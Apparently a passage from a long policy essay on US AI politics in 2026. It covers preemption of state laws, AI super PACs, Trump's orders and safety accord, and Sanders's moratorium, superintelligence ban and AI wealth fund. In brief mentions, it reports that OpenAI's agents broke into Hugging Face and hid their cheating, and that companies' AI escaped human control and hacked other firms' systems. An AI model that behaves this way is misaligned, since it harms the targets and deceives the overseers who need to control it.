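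The CCIA bases its case for preemption on cost, not accelerationism. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, cited state laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. He said that small businesses suffer most from such conflicts and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. This complaint is reasonable. The association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is much weaker. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

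In Congress, the proposals have become steadily less favourable to the industry. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

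On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing this clause with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep stronger ones in force. A company could then face new federal duties and still have to follow the strictest state's law, which is close to the opposite of what the industry wanted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Trahan also wants audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement.

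At the start of December 2026, states could still regulate AI, though the lawsuits might limit them. Democrats had won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which makes a broad ban on state laws unlikely in the next Congress. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them, so the Democrats can't easily impose their own version either.

### The political committees

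The largest organised opponent of AI regulation in the 2026 elections was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network began in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were among its other biggest donors.

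Andreessen's accelerationism is on record, but his business interests are enough to explain his donation. His firm invests in AI companies, which have an interest in fewer rules, and Brockman helps to run one. Leading the Future doesn't campaign on accelerationism. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes a statement from the group's strategist, Zac Moffatt, who spoke of America's opportunity "to continue leading the world in AI" and of policies that protect workers and families.

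Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so a company had a stake on that side too. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided at the time:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
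| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

On these figures Leading the Future did much better, but it spent money on many seats that its candidates would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reviewed federal filings a few days before the election and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, where they expected to have more influence.

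Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, was the most important target. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, and Leading the Future could present this as a warning to other legislators. But Stan reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network had helped to defeat an advocate of regulation but had not replaced him with an opponent of it. The network also lost support because of the fight. Brockman dropped plans for a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said he would not give again.

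The network also failed in the competitive November race where it spent the most. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

Some of the results suggest that voters oppose accelerationism. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The candidates' results are harder to interpret, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Stan cites a tally by Fortune in which most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them, so their party probably mattered more than their views on AI.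 White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But her figures combine the two industries, and crypto spent more.

Even the winning candidates this money supported were not always reliable allies. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, campaigned for "federal guardrails". UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network still intends to spend again in 2028.

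### Trump's answer to calls for a slowdown

Trump usually cites rivalry with China as his reason for resisting limits on AI. In May 2026 he refused to sign an executive order on reviewing AI models before release. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how he signed another version on 2 June. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees.

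The earlier draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing it after pushback from the industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". This reasoning is closer to Andreessen's argument than to a worry about China, although it doesn't make the administration accelerationist.

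The administration's trade policy casts some doubt on the China argument. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Lau and colleagues, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. A government that cared above all about staying ahead of China would have had a strong reason to refuse. Commercial interest explains the decision more simply, though defenders of the sales could say that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

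The administration also intervened in some model releases, including by imposing export controls on Anthropic's models. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a conservative essay against a pause, says that Trump shifted that summer from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of frontier models because of their implications for cybersecurity.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the June order's voluntary review, but he objected to letting the director of the National Security Agency decide which models deserve scrutiny. He feared that the government might use this power against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The objection is stronger for export controls, because companies can't decline them. It gives right-wing accelerationists a reason to prefer clear published rules to official discretion, if they must accept one or the other.

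By September the calls for a slowdown were coming from the heads of AI companies, and Trump still rejected them. He said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and on 29 September he promised not to "stifle" AI. The same day he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies developing or deploying frontier models:

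1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, so a company could legally release a model even after an auditor reported that the company's controls had failed. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and specifies no testing method.

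Nothing in the accord slows AI development. Its third layer resembles the first step of Amodei's plan for pacing but lacks the legal duty he wanted. Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated it as the solution, declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Sacks was speaking as a political ally of the president, so his approval is poor evidence of what declared accelerationists think. Neither Andreessen nor Verdon signed the accord. It avoids the two men's objection to political control because it leaves companies to police themselves, but Andreessen dislikes cartels and could still be uneasy about six powerful companies setting standards for everyone.

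### The division on the right

Many conservatives who oppose a pause aren't accelerationists. The Free Beacon essay accepts that AI carries immense risks and argues only that a treaty would fail to reduce them. Its main evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There were five recognised nuclear powers when states ratified it, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. According to the essay, American military protection persuaded allies such as Japan and South Korea not to build their own weapons. The essay also says that Chinese hackers have already used AI hacking tools against Taiwan.

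Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is arguably a fairly good record, and the essay's own explanation suggests that treaties work better when a powerful country backs them. The essay makes a stronger case against a halt by one country, which would leave its rivals free to continue. The whole argument depends on rivals refusing to cooperate or cheating, so someone who accepts it could support a universal pause with reliable verification.

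Other Republicans want restrictions now. According to Leicht, Senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed. His position is very different from Andreessen's, though sympathy with the concerns doesn't amount to support for the bill. Populists like Hawley distrust large technology companies, worry about jobs, and don't share the accelerationists' confidence that growth will provide for people who lose out.

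Leicht doubts that populists of the left and right can pass a pause together. Past ideas that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as a cap on credit card interest rates, have made no progress, and he thinks moderate legislators will avoid anything both fringes support. The alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium only had to block a law, but to pass one it would have to agree on the details. Leicht expects that domestic anger at technology companies would then crowd out the international treaty a pause needs. His doubts about a joint pause are convincing, but the same populists can keep blocking preemption.

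Republicans in Washington and in the states are also divided. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and a former technology sales manager, proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have protected whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things affect primaries, so this doesn't prove that Republican voters wanted his bill, but the administration's opposition didn't prevent him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

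Fiefia wants states to handle matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He isn't asking for a pause. He opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because, he said, "three years is a lifetime in AI". He sees that speed as a reason to let fifty legislatures try to regulate AI, while accelerationists often cite it to argue that regulators can't keep up.

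The industry-funded group Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida. Donalds then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed, according to NDTV Profit.

### Whether demanding no rules has worked

Leicht supports much of what the accelerationists want from AI but criticizes their politics. In *Failing the Future*, written in spring 2026, he says that even with a friendly president and a Republican Congress they had only managed a draw: "no moratorium, but no substantive regulation either". They had asked first for a ban on state laws and then for narrower exemptions, and had produced a national framework only when they had to. He suspects that some of them never meant the framework to pass.

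Leicht thinks this stalling will hurt accelerationists in several ways. People who argue that no rules are necessary can't help design good ones, so when Congress acts it will use other people's drafts. In the meantime, the least careful companies will cause harm that turns the public against the whole industry. In the 2028 primaries, a moderate politician will have no answer ready when a rival calls for a pause to protect lives and jobs. Leicht wants accelerationists to help pass a real law before then, with at least some help for workers and some outside oversight of AI companies.

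Events since then have mostly supported Leicht. By November a Democrat was rewriting the main preemption bill so that stronger state laws would survive, and the accelerationists had lost the Congress in which they could have struck a better bargain. Leicht was also right that the race against Bores would be a poor way to frighten legislators, since it drew more money for Bores than against him. But Leicht had expected the strategy to last until about 2028, and he didn't foresee the scale of the Republicans' midterm losses, which had causes besides AI.

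Leicht expected the accelerationists to answer that there was still time, and that the national framework and the super PACs would help them win. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and told its supporters to build a broad coalition. He is right about the votes, and blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one. But the same rule makes it harder to pass the national rulebook that Leading the Future says it wants.

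A better answer for accelerationists is that, if AI is improving as fast as they believe, each year without a binding federal law matters a great deal, and a backlash in 2028 may come too late to change much. For someone who values speed above everything, a federal stalemate could then be a success. This answer is weaker for Andreessen, who wants people to keep enjoying the benefits for decades and therefore needs voters to tolerate the industry. It is also weaker because several states have passed AI laws, which a federal stalemate leaves in force.

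Leicht's proposed compromise would require little of the largest companies beyond what they have already promised. Six of them accepted external auditors in the September accord, so a law requiring audits would mainly add a penalty for breaking that promise. An executive who opposes regulation because of its cost could probably accept that, but a committed right-wing accelerationist would find it harder because the government would then have the final say.

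## The left-wing case for stopping or slowing AI

Unlike right-wing accelerationists, Bernie Sanders wants the government to have the final say over AI, and to have it before companies build anything more powerful. In 2026 he introduced one Senate bill to halt the construction of data centres and another to ban superintelligence. Other people on the left want restraint for reasons he would reject, and some of them think AI barely works. All of these people are harder for left-accelerationists to answer than Andreessen, because none of them can be dismissed as a defender of big business.

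### The data-centre bill

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on 25 March. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wanted to give Congress time to write strong federal rules.

The bill as Sanders introduced it covers two kinds of site. The first is any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. An inspector could easily check those figures, but the second definition would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that forecasts the weather and runs no AI.

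The moratorium would block new data centre construction and halt projects already under way. Companies couldn't upgrade existing data centres either, but the bill doesn't define an upgrade. If replacing old chips with faster ones counts, the moratorium would restrict frontier training much more than a ban on new buildings alone. Otherwise, companies could keep adding computing power to existing sites.

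The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are "safe and effective" and don't threaten working families, civil rights or the future of humanity;
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies;
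- the communities affected can approve or reject each project;
- the projects create union jobs with strong labour standards.

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Forty-one senators could keep the moratorium in force for years by blocking that law under the Senate's 60-vote rule, just as they can now block the moratorium.

To stop companies from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws on all these subjects, so at first the ban would probably cover most of the world, including American allies. It would also give foreign chipmakers a chance to win customers. Chinese companies already had 41% of their home market for AI chips by the spring, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

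In the same article, Shakeel Hashim calls the bill poorly thought out. He complains that it doesn't define "safe" or "effective" and has no plan for an international treaty, and that export controls are at best a stopgap. He also quotes Nat Purser, who called it a "progressive policy grab bag". The missing definitions are forgivable, because the bill requires Congress to write a law and doesn't have to contain that law itself. The mix of policies is a bigger problem, because someone who mainly fears human extinction would have to wait for rules on apprenticeships, and someone who wants union jobs would have to wait for a test of whether AI threatens humanity.

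The bill's reporting requirements should appeal to left-accelerationists whatever they think of the halt. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, energy and water use, emissions, wages and jobs, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check the information. Williams and Srnicek wanted the left to understand the existing economy in detail before trying to plan a new one, and these reports would help it do that.

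Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reported that Ocasio-Cortez would probably introduce a companion bill in the House. In late April, Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) listed no cosponsors for the Senate bill and no action since its referral to the Commerce Committee. Congress had not passed the moratorium by December.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

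Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Between those dates, they narrowed its main definition. Their early summary covered systems that match human performance. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of their later press release, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

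On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If he was right, the early wording might have banned a product that OpenAI was already selling. Under the final wording, a court would have to decide that Astra was better than people at most things before the ban applied.

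The bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A second prohibition could affect existing models sooner. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar drew attention to the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face incident, so a strict regulator could argue that some models already meet the deception criterion.

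Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the temporary pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development. The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or shut it down.

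The prison terms would apply to company decision-makers and others who recklessly broke the law. The sponsors compare these terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their permission to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property, which the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Unlike the data-centre bill, this one would have the government seek treaties.

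The weakest part of this design is that the end of the pause would depend on the executive branch. The president appoints the heads of cabinet departments. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He could end the pause early by quickly appointing people who would write lenient rules. A president who wanted no advanced AI could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

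The Los Angeles Times reports that several current employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of present development. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

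The Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were still in committee in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when a new Congress meets. In December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he would revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He and Casar had wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won both chambers, and Democrats did win both. But it would still have to overcome the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto.

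### Sanders's argument for waiting

Sanders argues that AI could put huge numbers of people out of work and escape human control, and that a few billionaires should not decide whether to take those risks. He therefore wants development to wait until the public has set the rules.

His data-centre bill relies mainly on quotations from executives as evidence of the threat to jobs. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Jim Farley, Ford's head, expected it to eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. These forecasts differ so much that they can hardly both be right. They are also less damaging to the companies than they sound, because an executive who tells employers that his product can replace their staff is partly advertising it.

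Bernie Sanders has better evidence about control of AI than about jobs. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. Companies have little to gain from admitting this, so their admissions are more credible than the forecasts about jobs.

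The announcement also quotes the companies' own promises to stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Meta said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause or delay new models. Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to make the companies keep their word. This is a good argument even if the promises are sincere, because each company decides whether its own condition has been met, and it loses money if it decides that it has.

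Sanders's argument about democracy doesn't depend on any forecast. Even if AI threatened only one job in ten, the public would still have a claim to decide whether and how companies should build it. When Amodei asks what anyone would do with the extra time, Sanders can answer that Congress would write laws. But he told reporters in March that Congress was "totally unprepared" for what was already happening, so a pause that waits for Congress could last a long time. He would probably accept that, since he said in September that drivers heading for a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas.

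### Jodi Dean and the promise of a socialist AI

The political theorist Jodi Dean summed up a more radical objection in the title of a post, "AI is capital". In Marx's sense, capital is past labour that its owners use to get more labour out of people. On this view, companies took text, code and pictures that millions of people had made, trained models on them, and now sell the result to employers who want fewer or cheaper workers. AI is therefore not a neutral tool that happens to have the wrong owners.

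In the discussion under the post on jodi7768, Dean's Substack, one reader agreed that AI is not neutral but drew a conclusion close to left-accelerationism. The reader argued that AI is part of the means of production, so workers should take it over, and that under common ownership it would give them free time instead of threatening them with unemployment. A commenter on Dean's side, possibly Dean herself, accepted common ownership as a goal but warned against letting "our socialist future" become a "fetish preventing political contestation of AI". The concern is that people who picture workers owning AI one day can feel that the problem already has a solution and stop opposing what companies are building now. The commenter added that a left which does this is no different from the billionaires it opposes.

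This is a serious charge against the manifesto, which promises public control of technology without explaining how the public would get it. OpenAI and its rivals keep building, and the promise does not hinder them. But hope for a better use of technology can also lead people to fight its owners, as when a union demands shorter hours in return for accepting new machines. Srnicek believes in the promise and still supports today's data-centre protests as a source of bargaining power.

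The reply also pointed out that common ownership would let people decide which technologies deserve society's resources, and that they might not choose AI. It claimed, without citing a source, that 80% of Americans oppose AI. That is higher than the two-thirds in the NBC exit poll who expected AI to do more harm than good, and many of those people could still want AI for medicine or translation. Even so, left-accelerationists who want democratic planning have to accept that voters could choose much less AI than left-accelerationists would like.

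Another respondent went further, claiming that AI development "precludes" common ownership, but gave no mechanism. A plausible one is that workers lose the power to strike. If AI takes away that power before workers win control of AI, the left-accelerationist plan defeats itself. The danger is real, but "precludes" is too strong, because people who have lost their power at work can still vote, and the state can still take over a company.

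### The claim that AI's powers are exaggerated

Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Cory Doctorow are also hostile to the AI companies, but they reject the view of AI that alarms Sanders. Bender and three colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper that has been cited about 8,000 times. The phrase refers to systems that produce plausible text by learning which words tend to follow which, without reference to what the words mean. In a December 2025 speech, Doctorow similarly called AI "just a word guessing program" and described the boom around it as a bubble.

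Bender suggests replacing "AI" with "mathy maths" to show how odd it sounds to ask whether the machine understands. The charge of criti-hype, which Phillips disputes, builds on this technical argument. On this view, if the systems only imitate understanding, companies need another way to persuade investors and customers that they are worth trillions of dollars. Alarm about superintelligence provides one, and it also distracts the public from the harm the companies do now.

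If AI products are mostly hype, data centres use electricity and public subsidies for very little, and taxpayers or pension savers may bear the losses when the bubble bursts. These are good reasons to support a moratorium on data centres. Bender and Doctorow's views about AI fit several conditions of Sanders's bill, though they don't commit either of them to supporting it. Sceptics might particularly like the rule that AI products must be "effective" before release, because they expect many products to fail it.

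### Kagan-Kans's charge against the left

This scepticism was Dan Kagan-Kans's main target when he argued in Transformer in February 2026 that the left refuses to engage with AI. He found much the same argument, that AI predicts or recombines words and therefore can't think, in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1. He thinks the left treats a debatable account of how AI works as proof that it doesn't matter. He compares this to conservatives concluding that carbon dioxide couldn't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere.

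Kagan-Kans is mostly right about the technology. To predict words well across millions of different cases, a system may have to build some representation of the world, and companies now also train models to work through problems step by step. Policy should respond to what the systems can do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whether or not they understood what a computer is. His comparison with climate denial is a little unfair, though, because conservatives dismissed well-established science on the warming effect of carbon dioxide, while there is no consensus on how far AI will go.

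His charge against the left as a movement is weaker. His evidence comes mainly from magazines, a podcast host and social media, but many people on the left are bargaining over automation in unions or organising against data centres near their homes. A reader who replied to Hashim's article argued that most supporters of what he calls AI populism want cheap energy and refuse "to lose your job to the computer". Those demands don't depend on a theory of machine intelligence, and they have put more pressure on AI companies than most essays about the future of humanity have.

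The charge has also become less accurate since February. Sanders was a rare exception then, but the chair of the Progressive Caucus now sides with him, and in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the pause, the regulation and the ban. An essay on the left-wing site ZNetwork describes AI's progress in detail and asks readers to imagine a switch that could continue, pause or permanently end AI development. It mentions Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2026 and has stopped taking graduate students because he expects AI to displace the field within years. But its author suspects that most leftists know little about AI and aren't very interested in it, so Kagan-Kans still has a point.

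Opposition that concentrates on electricity bills and jobs also gives Congress little guidance on what AI models should be allowed to do. Landes counts about 33 successes among roughly 45 local ballot measures to restrict data centres in November, a lower success rate than the 40 out of 41 in another count, and finds that voters were mainly worried about electricity costs, noise and strain on infrastructure. Hashim noticed that the sponsors of the data-centre bill also emphasised different problems. At its launch, Sanders talked at length about the risk of human extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

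### One moratorium, two pictures of AI

Sanders believes that AI may soon act independently of human control, and he quotes the heads of AI companies to support this. Sceptics regard the same quotations as a sales pitch. They could agree with him about some of the job losses, since a manager who believes the pitch may dismiss people whose work AI can't do. They are much less likely to agree with him about superintelligence, because they think he wants to ban something that companies have no idea how to build, and that his campaign makes the companies' products look more impressive.

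People who disagree about how powerful AI will become can still vote for the same data-centre moratorium. Sanders wants it because more computing power could make AI too powerful, while a sceptic could want it because they expect the computing power to go to waste. Hashim's correspondent thinks Sanders is well placed to hold a coalition of both groups together because nobody suspects him of promoting big technology companies, so people who dislike the industry might believe him about extinction when they wouldn't believe Amodei.

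The coalition would be fragile, though. If investors lost faith in AI and construction stopped, the sceptics would have most of what they wanted, but Sanders would still worry about models that companies could train in existing data centres. If AI instead began to do most office work well, the sceptics would lose their main argument for the moratorium. The members would also disagree about when to lift it.

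### When development could resume

Sanders's conditions for ending the data-centre moratorium are close to what left-accelerationists want. Under both, the public would share the wealth that AI creates and workers would benefit from automation. Like the four demands of *Inventing the Future*, his bill would leave the companies privately owned. His ban on superintelligence is much further from the left-accelerationist position, since it could end only if Congress repealed it. By contrast, the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's statement, which Sanders quotes in his March bill, would end once there was scientific consensus and public support.

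The permanent ban also goes further than his argument for it. He usually objects to machines that people can't control, but the bill would ban any system that exceeds human performance in most domains, even a controllable one in a public laboratory. A left-accelerationist could support his pause and licensing system and ask him to add the institute's two conditions to the ban. If he refused, he would need a reason other than loss of control. He may, for example, doubt that anyone could prove in advance that a machine smarter than its makers would obey them.

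For the sceptics, a company could resume building once it showed that its product worked, was worth the electricity and didn't depend on public subsidies. A modest tool, such as transcription software, might meet those conditions more easily than Sanders's. But the sceptics are further than Sanders from left-accelerationism in one respect, because they doubt that AI can do the work full automation requires. If Doctorow is right about the bubble, a left-wing government could buy the data centres cheaply after a crash, but it would have to find some other use for them.

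On Dean's side of the argument, workers would first have to own the means of production and then decide, through democratic planning, whether they wanted AI; no safety test would be enough. The ZNetwork essay similarly asks whether people who distrust both companies and governments would have to keep a pause in place until they had changed society's basic institutions. Left-accelerationists want the same change of ownership but hope to use AI to bring it about, rather than change ownership first.

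If AI weakens workers as it spreads, those who wait to take it over will have less power when they try. But a movement strong enough to halt one of the richest industries in the world might also be strong enough to demand a share in owning it, and Dean's side would then need to explain why it should settle for a halt. The best explanation is probably that stopping something takes less power than running it. An alliance blocked the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws, but nobody has yet assembled a comparable majority for public ownership of AI.

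## Whether AI built by private firms can be redirected

There are now several plans for public ownership of AI, and they differ in what they would transfer. Some would give the public money from AI companies, others a say in what the companies do, and others the means to build AI without them. Money alone would not be enough for left-accelerationists, because they claim that people can use technology built for profit for other ends.

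### Public shares in AI companies

Sanders proposed the most ambitious plan in June 2026, before his bill to ban superintelligence. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would impose a tax, payable in shares, on any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including data centres, chips and advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to a public fund, which would then own half the company without paying for it. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but a 10% stake would shrink to 5%. The American Action Forum, a critic of the bill, points out that it would override company bylaws on issuing shares.

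The president would choose seven commissioners from lists supplied by Congress, and they would cast the fund's votes and name directors to each company's board. The bill would let those directors put workers' welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit, and protect them from lawsuits for doing so. This provision should interest left-accelerationists most, because it would change what the people running a company may aim for. With half the votes, the fund would need the support of only a few other shareholders to form a majority. It would also receive a proportional share of every class of stock, so founders who control a company through special voting shares would lose half their voting weight.

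However, the commission may not use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their conduct. This is a normal safeguard against monopoly, but it would prevent the fund from making all the laboratories slow down together, which a common owner would be unusually well placed to do. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but under his bill the fund could slow one company, which would then lose ground to the others.

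*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But companies that spend everything they earn on chips pay little or nothing to shareholders, and the bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from somewhere else, at least at first.

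If the payments did arrive, they would give voters a reason to want AI companies to grow. A pause that halved the companies' value would halve everyone's cheque. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, has given residents a similar interest in oil. A crash would hurt people who had come to rely on the payments, although Sanders is right that the public can't lose money on shares it paid nothing for.

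Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who came up with the idea of the tax, defend its legality in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* with a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. A court could accept that taxes need not be in cash and still see a large difference between taking oyster shells and taking half of a company. The bill would also make it harder for companies to raise money, because for every new share they sold to an investor, they would have to give another to the fund for free. AI companies raise money constantly, so they would probably borrow more or build less.

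Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans. But the US government already owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The two best-known cases show that income and control don't always go together. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and got no seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake was recently worth about $41 billion. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government holds a "golden share" that lets it veto some decisions.

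OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something closer to the Intel arrangement. According to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026), he discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and thought other leading AI companies should contribute as much. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5% of six such companies at about $800 billion. Sanders told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2026) that such offers might be an attempt to "buy off the public". Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect voluntary deals to bring non-voting shares, and they warn that a later administration could cancel them. They are right about redirection, because a 5% stake without votes would give the government some of the profit without changing how the companies earn it.

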